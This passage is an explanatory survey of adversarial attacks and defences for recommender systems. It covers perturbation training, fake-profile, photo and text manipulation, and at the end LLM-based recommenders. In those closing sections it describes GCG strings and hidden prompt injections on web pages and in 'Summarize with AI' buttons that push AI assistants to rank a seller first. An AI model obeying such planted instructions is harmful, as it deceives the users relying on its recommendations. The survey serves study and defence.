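By 2021, more than 15 papers had proposed recommenders based on APR, including some for extending song playlists. In *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) examined which other aspects of recommendation quality the gain in accuracy had made worse.

They suspected that APR would favour popular items because of how BPR chooses its triples. BPR takes the chosen item i from the users' records and picks j at random from the items the user did not choose. In their Amazon data, the most popular 20% of products received 57% of the ratings. These products were therefore i in about 57% of the triples but j in only about 20%, so training pulled them towards users much more often than it pushed them away.

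BPR has this bias too, but its adjustments soon become tiny. On the Amazon data, the factor 1 − σ(lead) fell below 0.01 for more than 85% of triples after a few passes. Under APR, the corresponding factor for the perturbed embeddings stayed above 0.1 for more than 90% of triples, even after 100 more passes. The strong adjustments that made APR more accurate could therefore keep adding to the bias.

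The results for lists of 50 items on Amazon fit this explanation:

| Measure | BPR | APR |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.0656 | 0.0687 |
| Average number of ratings per recommended product | 106.6 | 131.3 |
| Share of products that appear in at least one list | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Share of each list taken by the less popular 80% of products | 35.4% | 28.3% |

APR improved nDCG by 4.6% but increased the average popularity of the recommended products by 23%. Nearly a tenth of the catalogue no longer appeared in anyone's list. On a small MovieLens dataset, average popularity rose by only 0.4%, and the share of films recommended to anyone didn't change. Anelli and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

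The 2020 experiments with repeated steps, though they had a different purpose, show that the loss of variety isn't peculiar to the Amazon data. Before any attack, the BPR model for Last.fm recommended 6,220 different items across all users' top tens, while the APR model recommended only 3,847. On the larger MovieLens dataset in that study, the number fell from 2,247 films to 1,486. Recommending a third fewer items could easily matter more to a shop or a music service than a few percent of nDCG, and especially to the sellers and musicians who disappear from the lists.

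### Why accuracy improves

He and colleagues had shown that APR works but offered only a general explanation in terms of overfitting. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, proposed a more exact one. They first dropped the ordinary BPR loss and trained only on the loss under perturbation. The results were not significantly different, so they could study a simpler objective and split it into two parts:

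max L(Θ + Δ) = L(Θ) + [max L(Θ + Δ) − L(Θ)]

The maximum covers all changes Δ no longer than ε. The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. The term in brackets, called sharpness, measures how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move a little. Minimising the sum favours parameters in a flat region, where nearby parameters also have low loss.

Suppose one set of embeddings has a training loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.90 after a small perturbation, while another has a training loss of 0.12 that rises only to 0.20. Training with BPR would favor the first set, and training with APR would favor the second. The training data is only a sample of what people like, so the loss on new choices will differ somewhat from the loss on old ones. Parameters in a flat region, like the second set, are more likely to keep the loss low on new choices. Chen and colleagues support this with a known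 upper limit on the expected loss for new data, but the limit doesn't guarantee that the flatter model will have the lower loss.

If flatness is what helps, the training program may not need to compute perturbations at all. APR has to calculate the gradient twice, once to find the perturbation and once to adjust the embeddings, which nearly doubles the training time. Chen and colleagues replaced this with a penalty on rapid change. Their method, SharpCF, compares the scores of chosen items with the scores the model gave them three passes earlier:

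L_SharpCF = L_BPR + λ × (average squared change in those scores)

On a dataset of books from Amazon, one pass through the data took 127.8 seconds with BPR, 230.1 with APR and 128.9 with SharpCF. On average over four datasets, SharpCF was 6.82% more accurate than APR. APR beat BPR on all four, which a separate research group at the payments company Visa had now confirmed. But the best method in the comparison used no adversarial perturbation. Perturbation, which recommender researchers had borrowed as a form of attack, had turned out to be one of several ways to find flat regions.

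Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) raise a puzzle in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures, although Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a small gain on handwritten digits. In recommenders, many studies have found that it improves accuracy. But adversarial training in vision trains a classifier to give the same answer for a range of altered pictures, while APR trains a recommender to give good answers over a range of altered parameters. The objective that Chen and colleagues derived from APR is the same as that of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to make models generalise better, so it is less surprising that APR doesn't reduce accuracy as adversarial training usually does in vision.

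Zhang and colleagues looked for a mathematical explanation in a much simpler recommender. It has a single item, which each user either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1). They proved that, after some ordinary training, one further pass with the adversarial loss leaves a lower probability of error than one further pass without it. The perturbation must be small enough for this to hold:

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ)

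Here u is the user's embedding, ū is the average user embedding, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The users' embeddings must also vary little compared with the length of ū. A second theorem gives the same result when the training data includes fake users.

The proof compares the two methods after one more pass, not at the end of training. Adding the second loss makes the adjustments larger, so part of the advantage may be faster learning. The experiment by He et al. is better evidence because their BPR model had nearly stopped improving before APR raised its accuracy.

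### Back to fake users

Zhang and colleagues' second theorem connects APR to fake-profile attacks, which He and colleagues had set aside. Fake profiles harm a recommender by changing the embeddings it learns. Training that makes a model less sensitive to changed embeddings might therefore also protect it against fake profiles. Unlike a detector, this training wouldn't require information about what the profiles look like.

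Another paper from the same team, *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tested this on several datasets. The team added fake users, equal in number to 1% of the real users, to promote five items that had appeared in nobody's top 50. The table shows the average share of real users who had a given target item in their top 50 after the attack, for matrix factorisation on Gowalla. VAT is the team's own method. The DP and Rev attacks compute their fake profiles by optimisation.

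| Attack | No defence | APR | SharpCF | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.204% | 0.121% |
| Bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.169% | 0.101% |
| DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.303% | 0.028% |
| Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.350% | 0.103% |

APR worked very well against DP, cutting its reach from 60 users per target item to about 10. Against the other three attacks, it did slightly worse than no defence, but the results varied so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance. On Yelp, APR reduced the success of all four attacks. On a dataset of news readers, it raised the success rate of the random attack on matrix factorisation from 0.032% to 0.083%, a difference well outside the variation between runs.

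SharpCF made the Gowalla recommender more accurate but also easier to manipulate. This is strong evidence against treating generalisation and security as the same thing, because a model can make better predictions for ordinary users while also learning more from fake ones.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason. The users most likely to see a promoted item were those whose recorded choices the model reproduced most closely. A fake profile creates a false link between ordinary items and the promoted item, and a model that closely fits a user's history is more likely to learn that link too. Which users were affected also changed during training. In ten checks over 300 training passes, most users were never affected, and almost none were affected every time.

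A single budget for everyone therefore gives some users more protection than they need and others too little. Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT) sets the perturbation budget separately for each user and updates it as the model learns. It aims to give larger perturbations to the users whose histories the model fits most closely. VAT reduced the success of attacks by an average of 21.5% compared with the best competing defence, and it kept the gain in accuracy. On Gowalla without an attack, the hit ratio for lists of 20 was 11.4% with BPR-style training alone, 13.1% with APR and 13.4% with VAT.

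The team's theoretical paper derives individual budgets differently. In the inequality above, the largest safe perturbation depends on the length of the user's embedding, so users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger changes. Zhang and colleagues built this rule into a method, PamaCF. They report that it improved the average accuracy of the underlying recommender by 13.84% and reduced the success of attacks by 44.92% compared with the best other defence they tested.

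## Altered product photos

Sellers can attack some recommenders by altering the product photos they upload. They don't need to edit the company's embeddings, which outsiders can't do, or wait for the recommender to train on their input, as they would with fake profiles. Some shops run an image network on the photo before they rank the product, and the photo consists of pixels, like the panda picture. Attacks from computer vision therefore worked on these recommenders with very few changes, though the defences transferred less well.

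### From photo to score

He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, described the recommender that most of the later studies attack. Its full name is Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking. They argued that nobody buys a T-shirt on Amazon without seeing it, yet recommenders usually ignored what products looked like. VBPR scores a product in four steps:

1. It takes one photo of item i.
2. An image network, trained beforehand on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, processes the photo. VBPR doesn't use the label. It takes the output of a layer near the end of the network, a list of 4,096 numbers called the feature vector, f_i.
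3. A table of learned weights, E, compresses the feature vector into a short list of perhaps 10 or 20 numbers, E f_i, which describe the aspects of a product's appearance that matter to buyers.
4. VBPR takes the inner product of this list and a second embedding for the user, θ_u, which stands for the user's visual taste. It adds the result to the ordinary collaborative score.

The complete formula is

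ŷ_ui = α + β_u + β_i + p_u · q_i + θ_u · (E f_i) + b · f_i

The term p_u · q_i is plain matrix factorisation. β_i measures how much people like the item in general, and b · f_i measures how much they like its look. α and β_u are the same for every item, so they don't affect a user's ranking, and BPR training leaves them out. Training adjusts everything else in the formula except f_i, because the image network stays fixed.

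In an invented example, the collaborative terms give a sandal a score of 0.4 for some user. The user's visual taste is (2, −1) and the sandal's compressed features are (0.3, 0.1), so the visual term adds 2×0.3 − 1×0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 0.9. If the seller alters the photo so that the compressed features become (0.5, −0.1), the visual term rises to 1.1 and the total to 1.5, without the seller changing any parameters or creating any accounts.

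He and McAuley measured how often the model scored an item the user had chosen above one the user hadn't, where random guessing gives 0.5. For women's clothing on Amazon, adding photos to matrix factorisation raised the figure from 0.702 to 0.783. For items with fewer than five recorded choices, it rose from 0.528 to 0.681. Photos helped less for phones and accessories, where the overall figure rose from 0.792 to 0.805.

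New products gain the most from the use of photos because their embeddings q_i have had little or no training, so their scores depend mostly on the photo. This also makes them the easiest products to promote with an altered photo, and their sellers probably have the strongest reason to try.

Sellers often have the opportunity to submit altered photos, too. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues point out that a shop with millions of products can hardly photograph them all itself. Amazon lets sellers upload their own pictures, and YouTube lets creators upload their own video thumbnails.

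To calculate the alteration, an attacker needs the slope of the score ŷ for each pixel of the photo x. The chain rule of calculus splits it in two:

∂ŷ/∂x = ∂ŷ/∂f · ∂f/∂x

Here ∂f/∂x describes how the pixels affect the features, and ∂ŷ/∂f describes how the features affect the score. An attacker who knows both can run FGSM on the photo using the recommender's score instead of a classifier's loss.

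### Training against perturbed features

Three of the four researchers who developed APR were also among the first to try this. In *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2018) trained VBPR on images from Pinterest and applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, the same value as in the panda picture. (This Tang is not the one who tested fake profiles on Gowalla.) They show the result for one user and four images. After the attack, VBPR no longer ranked the image the user had chosen above the other three.

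They saw two possible causes. Small changes to the pixels might cause large changes in the features, as in Goodfellow's image classifiers. Or small changes in the features might cause large changes in the recommender's output, as happened when He and colleagues perturbed its embeddings. Both could be true for different photos.

Their remedy, Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), addresses only the recommender's overreaction. Training against altered pixels would have meant retraining the image network as well. Tang and colleagues expected this to be slow, and they feared that such a large network would overfit the sparse records of users' choices. They perturbed the feature vector instead:

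ŷ′_ui = p_u · (q_i + E(f_i + Δ_i)), with ‖Δ_i‖ ≤ ε

This is a simplified VBPR in which one user embedding covers both visual and other tastes. The rest follows APR.

AMR made recommendations more accurate, as APR had. In a test that ranked one withheld item among 999 others, the share of users who got it in their top ten (the hit ratio) rose from 18.3% to 20.3% on Pinterest, and from 17.5% to 18.6% for women's products on Amazon. AMR did not become robust simply by ignoring the photos, since the hit ratio on Pinterest improved by 74% for images that nobody had chosen in the training data and by only 6.2% for the rest.

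The table shows how much nDCG fell under adversarial perturbations:

| Budget | Amazon, VBPR | Amazon, AMR | Pinterest, VBPR | Pinterest, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| ε = 0.1 | 30.4% | 5.3% | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| ε = 0.2 | 67.7% | 20.2% | 31.8% | 18.4% |

The reduction from 8.7% to 1.4% is the most favourable comparison in the table. At ε = 0.2, AMR still lost a fifth of its nDCG on Amazon.

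Tang and colleagues conclude that image changes too small for people to see significantly reduce accuracy. But the losses in the table seem to come from perturbed feature vectors, which AMR also trains against. A given change in the features may not correspond to any real photo, and an invisible change to a photo may move the features much further than these budgets allow.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, later attacked the pixels. They used images of men's products from Amazon and changed pixel values by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, about nine times the change to the panda image. FGSM cut VBPR's hit ratio for lists of ten from 71.3% to 4.7%, and AMR's from 71.2% to 4.3%, so AMR gave no protection in this test. The test may be unfair to AMR, because Yin and colleagues trained it adversarially for only five passes, while Tang and colleagues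 used 2,000.

### Sandals that pass for running shoes

A dishonest seller has more to gain from promoting particular products than from ruining the recommendations for everyone. Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) designed an attack called TAaMR to promote a whole category of products. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the idea with a competitor who wants to sell more sandals. The recommender rarely suggests sandals but often suggests running shoes, so the attacker alters the sandal photos, using FGSM or its iterative form, until the image network classifies them as running shoes.

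This is an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier. The attacker needs full knowledge of the image network and has to see the recommendation lists to choose the two categories, but doesn't need to know the recommender's parameters. The attack works even though the label doesn't appear in VBPR's formula, because the features come from a layer shortly before the label. A change that makes the label "running shoe" usually also makes the features more like those of running shoes. According to Anelli and colleagues, TAaMR's designers found that AMR protected the recommender only partly.

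Liu and Larson (2021) attacked the ranking itself with a method they called adversarial item promotion (AIP). They studied new products without any ratings, for which the recommender can use only the photo. Yin and colleagues describe three versions. An insider who has the user embeddings can calculate which features would raise the new product's score. An expert who knows only the image network can choose a popular product as a "hook" and make the new product's features resemble the hook's. In the third version, the attacker edits the photo with software such as Photoshop, which requires no calculation.

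Yin and colleagues repeated both studies' calculated attacks on the data for men's products, again with a budget of 16 brightness steps. The average predicted score of the promoted items rose by 4.3 points in the insider version of AIP and by 5.3 in the hook version. TAaMR raised it by 6.4 with FGSM and by 7.4 with the iterative attack. Oddly, the insider attack raised the score least, although that attacker knew the most and aimed directly at the score. These points have no fixed scale, and as Lam and Riedl's fake profiles had shown, a higher predicted score doesn't always put an item in more lists.

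### Attacking through the outputs alone

Cohen and colleagues designed an attack for a seller who can't see inside the recommender. Black-box attacks on image classifiers typically estimate how each pixel affects the output by trial and error, which takes at least tens of thousands of queries. But many visually-aware recommenders use an unmodified public image network, so the seller can download the same network and compute exactly how the image features change with the pixels (∂f/∂x). The seller then has to estimate only how the recommender's score changes with those features (∂ŷ/∂f), which means 2,048 slopes for the network in their tests.

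To estimate these slopes, the seller uploads slightly different versions of the photo and observes how the score changes. Suppose there were only two features. One version changes the features by (0.1, 0.1) and raises the score by 0.01. Another changes them by (0.1, −0.1) and raises the score by 0.03. The only slopes that fit both results are 0.2 and −0.1.

With 2,048 features, calculating the slopes exactly would take 2,048 uploads for every step of the attack. Cohen and colleagues used 32 or 64. This leaves infinitely many sets of slopes that fit, so they chose the set with the smallest overall length. Using fewer uploads was also more effective, as the attack failed with all 2,048. They attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that the exact slopes suited only those particular versions of the photo.

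The attacker then changes each pixel by at most one brightness step in the estimated direction and starts another round. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because further rounds made the noise noticeable, mostly on the white backgrounds common in product photos. With 32 uploads per round, promoting one product to one user took 640 uploads.

Shops usually show an ordered list, not scores. In that case the attacker replaces the score with

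1 − r/N

where r is the product's position and N is the number of products in the shop. This is a crude estimate, but the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's slope, so the scale doesn't matter. To see the target's list, the attacker creates an account with the same purchase history.

If the product ranks too low to appear in the visible part of the list, the attacker sets up a helper account with the target's history plus one extra item, chosen so that the product does appear. The attacker estimates the slopes using this account and subtracts the extra item's influence.

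Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon data with 455,412 items of clothing and 224,852 electronics products, choosing 100 random pairs of a user and a product in each. Almost none of the products would have been in the user's top 20 beforehand. The table shows how many were there afterwards, with VBPR as the recommender:

| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
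| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| Predicted scores | 58% | 27% |
| The complete ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

Attacks that used only items' positions worked almost as well as attacks that used their scores. The electronics results are worrying because photos had improved VBPR's accuracy by just 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing. A shop could add photos for a tiny gain in accuracy and still give sellers a way to manipulate its recommendation lists.

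One figure is odd, because an attacker who sees only the top 1% of the electronics ranking shouldn't do better than one who sees all of it. On a second recommender, DeepStyle, the same attack succeeded for 20% of the electronics pairs. The sample of 100 pairs is small, but chance alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

Most sellers would rather reach many customers than one. Cohen and colleagues simulated this with 200 extra accounts, each with one random product in its history. Trying to raise the promoted product's score for each account in turn failed, because changes that raised it for one account lowered it for others. Concentrating on accounts where the product already scored fairly well worked better. With the top 1% of the ranking visible, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of all users. In the Gowalla tests, 131 fake profiles had put unpopular places in the lists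 of 1.8% of users, but those lists had 50 entries and the data were quite different.

The attack still depends heavily on how the shop works. Even the top 1% of the clothing catalogue contains more than 4,500 products. A marketplace might also notice a seller who replaces the same photo hundreds of times, or might update its features too slowly for the attack to be practical. The attack is also black-box only with respect to the recommender. If the shop had trained its own image network, the seller would have to hope that an attack calculated on a public network would transfer to it.

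### Visible changes

The calculated attacks above all try to keep the photo looking normal. As a cruder comparison, Cohen and colleagues replaced the product's photo with that of the most popular product in its category. This raised products by thousands of places on average but rarely got them into the top 20. Mixing a faint copy of the popular photo into the original did no better, so resemblance to a bestseller alone does not explain the effect of the calculated attacks.

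The only other visible change in these studies is the edited photo in Liu and Larson's third version. None of the studies put a calculated patch, like Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, on a product photo. One might work, since product photos often carry logos and discount badges, and a patch disguised as a badge might not bother customers much.

### Stable labels and unstable rankings

By 2020, vision researchers could use adversarial training to make image networks considerably harder to fool. A shop could put one of these hardened networks in its recommender without changing anything else. Anelli and colleagues tested this approach with 54 combinations of attack, defence and recommender, on two Amazon clothing datasets and one from Tradesy, a site for second-hand clothes.

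They used the sandal scenario and measured what share of the recommended items came from the promoted category. If three of the 20 products in a list are sandals, the share is 0.15. A second measure gives more weight to sandals near the top. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative form, and one that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2017. The Carlini–Wagner attack returns to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues and searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label:

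minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

The function g is positive while the network scores another label above the target, and reaches zero when the target label scores highest. The number c sets the trade-off between reaching the target label and keeping the change small. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, whereas this attack can change a few pixels a lot and most of them hardly at all. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may not resist large changes to a few.

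Anelli and colleagues found that hardened networks did not always protect the recommender against strong attacks such as Carlini–Wagner. The word "inefficacy" in their title is stronger than this finding, but a shop still couldn't rely on a hardened network.

The weakness makes sense given what adversarial training asks of a classifier. It has to keep the label correct, and the features can move as long as the label doesn't change. A recommender never uses the label. When a photo's features change from f to f′, the visual part of the score in the simplified VBPR changes by

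p_u · E(f′ − f)

and any such change can move the product past its competitors.

Suppose a network has two features. One is negative for sandals and positive for running shoes, and the other measures colour. The label depends only on whether the shoe feature is above zero. One user's score is 0.5 times the shoe feature plus 2 times the colour feature, so a sandal with features (−1, 0.2) scores −0.1.

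| Attack | Features | Label | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0.2) | Sandal | −0.1 |
| On the label, ordinary network | (1, 0.2) | Running shoe | 0.9 |
| On the label, hardened network | (−0.2, 0.2) | Sandal | 0.3 |
| On the ranking | (−1, 0.5) | Sandal | 0.5 |

The hardened network stops the label attack, so the defence works by the standards of image classification. But the sandal's score still rises from −0.1 to 0.3, which moves it above every product with a score in between. In a shop with hundreds of thousands of products, that could be a great many.

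An attack on the ranking, such as Liu and Larson's, can work without changing the label a classifier assigns. A classifier has to label both red and blue sandals "sandal", so its training does little to keep the colour feature stable. But buyers may care about colour a great deal, and E is learned from their purchases. A defence for recommenders would have to keep the features stable in every direction that E uses, or train the image network against changes in the ranking itself. Tang and colleagues had considered such training too slow and too likely to overfit.

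### Filtering the photos

Yin and colleagues tried to undo the alteration before the photo reaches the image network. They trained a filter on pairs of original and altered photos to restore an altered photo so that its pixels, and its features inside an image network, match the original's. Matching both suits a recommender better than protecting the label does. The shop can add the filter without retraining its model.

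An optional step shrinks the filtered photo by a random amount, up to 12 pixels in each direction, and pads it back to full size. This is meant to disturb whatever remains of a carefully calculated pattern.

The main test altered the photos with a budget of 16 and ranked one withheld item per user against 20 others. These are the hit ratios for the top ten on Amazon men's products:

| Photos | VBPR, no filter | With filter | With filter and random resizing |
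|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.1% |
| FGSM | 4.7% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Iterative attack | 0.0% | 14.5% | 44.2% |

The filter does no harm to ordinary photos and almost completely reverses FGSM. Against the iterative attack, the result was 44.2%, which is worse than chance, though Yin and colleagues describe it as decent performance. A recommender that put the 21 items in random order would place the withheld one in the top ten 47.6% of the time (10/21). On the second dataset, Amazon fashion, the best result under the iterative attack was 43.1%, also below chance.

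The filter helps, because the undefended recommender had pushed the right item to the bottom of nearly every list. But the filtered lists are still in roughly random order, which is no use to a customer. The test is also very harsh, since the attacker knows the whole model and can alter the photos of competing products, while real sellers control only their own.

In another respect the test was too easy, because Yin and colleagues calculated the altered photos against VBPR and its image network without the filter in front. Vision researchers had already seen many defences look strong until someone attacked them with a better method. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in the gradient calculation, which might lower the hit ratio further.

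The results against promotion attacks look better. With a budget of 16, the filter reduced the rise in the promoted items' predicted scores by about 97% for the insider version of AIP, 98% for the hook version and 87% for the iterative version of TAaMR. Again, the attackers seem not to have known about the filter, and the test didn't measure how many lists the products entered.

Yin and colleagues also built a detector, which compares each photo with its filtered version and flags the photo if their features differ too much. When the attacker had a budget of 16, the detector classified 94.6% of the men's products and 96.7% of the fashion products correctly. With a budget of 8, accuracy on men's products fell to 88.3%. About half of the test photos were altered, but a real shop would have a much smaller share. If the detector flagged 5% of unaltered photos, a shop with a million of them would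 have to check 50,000.

### Recommenders that combine photos and text

More recent work covers multimodal recommenders, which combine several kinds of content, such as photos and written descriptions. *Band Together* (2026) proposes a form of adversarial training that coordinates these kinds of content. It is meant to stop attackers from promoting items by altering the inputs to a trained recommender, as a seller could do by uploading a new photo.

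New products are still a particular concern. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026), on robust recommendations for items without a history, cites two other methods for protecting multimodal recommenders. DVIB uses an information bottleneck, which encourages a model to discard input details that don't help its predictions. Mirror Gradient, like SharpCF, looks for flat regions of the loss. SharpCF had left a recommender easier to manipulate with fake profiles. Flatness may work better against altered photos, because they disturb a model after training, but the SharpCF result is a reason to test it against actual attacks.

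## Altered product descriptions and recommenders built on language models

Sellers who upload product photos usually write the titles and descriptions too. If a recommender uses that text instead of learning only from recorded behaviour, a seller can alter the trained model's input by changing the words, just as they can by changing a photo. Recommender researchers therefore turned to attacks that others had developed for text classifiers and chatbots.

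### How text becomes an input

A text-aware recommender uses a language model to turn each product description into an embedding. The embedding contributes to the product's score alongside what the recommender learned from users' behaviour, much as photo features do in VBPR. Like photos, text helps most with new products.

Other recommenders use a large language model (LLM), a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In one design, the prompt lists the titles of products a user liked, adds the title of a candidate, and asks whether the user would enjoy the candidate. The LLM's predicted probability of "yes" is the candidate's score. AI search engines and shopping assistants instead give the LLM a customer's question and the text of several products, and it writes an answer recommending some of them.

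People other than sellers can also supply text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that summarises customer reviews. Anyone who posts a review could use its text to promote one product or discredit another.

Miyato and colleagues could perturb word embeddings directly, but a seller who attacks a recommender can submit only text, and so has to search for a combination of whole words and characters that raises the score.

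### Replacing a few words in a title

Jinghao Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team that developed VAT, describe their work in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* as the first attack on LLM-based recommenders. They altered only product titles, without changing the trained models, and tested four recommenders on Amazon data.

Their most effective method was usually TextFooler, which other researchers had built to fool text classifiers. It finds the words that most affect the model's output and tries similar words in their place, rejecting replacements that change the meaning or grammar too much. For this attack, it kept replacements that raised the predicted score, averaged over many users.

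The table shows results for beauty products on RecFormer, one of the four recommenders. The middle column is the average share of users whose top 50 included a given target product. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so fluent text usually scores low.

| Title | Users reached | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46% | 612 |
| Positive words added at the end | 0.39% | 1,189 |
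| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 to attract customers | 0.58% | 502 |
| Typing errors added (DeepWordBug) | 2.13% | 2,262 |
| Similar words substituted (TextFooler) | 2.84% | 961 |

TextFooler changed an average of 3.7 words per title, and the altered products reached about six times as many users. Overall recommendation quality barely changed, with nDCG falling from 0.0126 to 0.0122. Adding simple praise made the products slightly less visible.

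These figures come from a version of RecFormer not trained on the shop's own data. After such training, the model was harder to manipulate, but TextFooler still raised the share of users reached from 0.45% to 1.89%. The random and bandwagon attacks with fake profiles slightly lowered that share. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the model relies mainly on text.

The attack needed about 104 queries per title and access to the model's predicted scores, which a seller would struggle to get from a large shop. Altering titles to fool a substitute recommender worked only if the substitute and the target used the same underlying LLM. Titles altered to fool TALLRec raised the average predicted probability of a purchase on CoLLM, which also uses LLaMA, from 21.6% to 27.3%. Titles altered to fool RecFormer, which uses a different language model, lowered it to 20.6%, so a seller who chose the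 wrong substitute could make the product less visible.

### Rewriting the whole description

Word substitution keeps most of the original text. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a small language model to write entirely new descriptions. It first learned from descriptions in the same shop, and then from two losses together:

L = L_text + λ Σ max(s_max − s + m, 0)

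L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which keeps the writing fluent. In the second term, s is the target product's score for a user, s_max is the highest score that user gives any product, and m is a small margin. If s is 4.3, s_max is 4.8 and m is 0.01, the term is 0.51. It shrinks as s approaches s_max. λ sets the weight of promotion relative to fluency.

This method draws on text generation more than on any earlier attack. For comparison, Oh and colleagues tried three existing attacks on text classifiers, which changed the products' ranks much less. The table shows the average rank of the target books on Amazon, where a lower number is better for the seller.

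| Recommender | Original | GPT-4 rewrite | Attack with full knowledge | Attack through outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 579.4 | 366.0 | 385.0 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 522.8 | 394.8 | 456.5 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 542.6 | 497.1 | 529.2 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 549.7 | 514.7 | 540.1 |

On HybridMF, the full-knowledge attack raised the targets' share of all top-20 places from 10.9% to 55.9%. The targets were about 100 books, or 1% of the catalogue, yet they held a tenth of the places before the attack, so the researchers probably ranked them against only about 1,000 other books. Reaching the top of a full catalogue would be harder.

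The version of the attack that relies on the recommender's outputs is also harder than it sounds. Oh and colleagues argue that rewriting a description is more practical than creating fake users, but their attacker still needs fake accounts to query the recommender and train a substitute model, with limits of perhaps 5,000 accounts and 50 queries each.

To judge the writing, five people each chose the most realistic of three descriptions 20 times. They chose the attack's text 32 times and text from GPT-2, an older language model, 9 times. The other 59 choices presumably went to the original, so the attack's text was believable but usually not the most convincing. Some descriptions contained invented details. Oh and colleagues consider this less relevant for an attacker, though a customer who bought the wrong book might complain.

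Tang, Du and colleagues had trained the recommender AMR against perturbed photo features. When Oh and colleagues used AMR with text, the attack didn't increase the targets' share of top-20 places. They suggest that adversarial training helped. It might have, but nobody tested AMR without it, and FDSA, which had no adversarial training, also resisted well, probably because it depends less on text.

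### Changing a language model's answer

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave the language model Llama-2 a list of ten invented coffee machines and asked for affordable ones. They wanted it to recommend a $199 machine that it almost never mentioned, so they added a short string s to that machine's entry and searched for

the s that minimises −ln Pr(an answer that lists the target first)

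They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers had designed to make chatbots give harmful answers despite their safety training. GCG starts with a string of meaningless filler. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for one piece of the string, then swaps one in. The gradient only guides the choice, because the string must always consist of real words, word fragments or symbols.

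After 100 rounds, the expensive machine came first. The string was gibberish that any customer would notice, and calculating it required full access to the model. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the ten products, the string improved the machine's position in only about 40% of 200 trials. For a cheaper machine that usually ranked second, a string calculated for one fixed order lowered its position about as often as it raised it.

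Shuffling the products during the search largely solved this problem, much as averaging over photos had done for the stop-sign stickers.

Readable text can also manipulate rankings. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), one language model writes text to insert and keeps revising it based on how another model ranks the product. With this text, products that had usually ranked in the bottom half consistently came first. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) adapts PAIR, a similar trial-and-error method for attacking chatbots, to recommenders that read the web.

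### Tests and attempts on live services

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without computing gradients, by putting instructions into text that the LLM is supposed to treat only as information. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested this on two AI search engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They built web pages for invented cameras, with instructions hidden in tiny white text.

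When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% with them. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. In most tests, the researchers told the search engine to look on their own website, whereas a real seller would first have to get a page into the search results.

Nestaas and colleagues also let several sellers attack at once. Each of four competing products gained when its seller attacked, whatever the other sellers did, but as more sellers attacked, all four products were recommended less often than if none had. When the page contained several attacks, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. Microsoft acknowledged the vulnerability and began building more protections.

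Companies have since tried something similar on real customers. According to PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems*, Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. The prompts were in "Summarize with AI" buttons and instructed the user's assistant to remember a company as trustworthy or recommend it first in future. Because the assistant can keep these instructions in its memory, they can affect its recommendations after the user leaves the page. The count doesn't show how often the prompts succeed.

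The security company Zscaler found a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency, with hidden instructions for AI agents to rank it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that Zscaler tested 26 models on the fake site. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated it as legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison.

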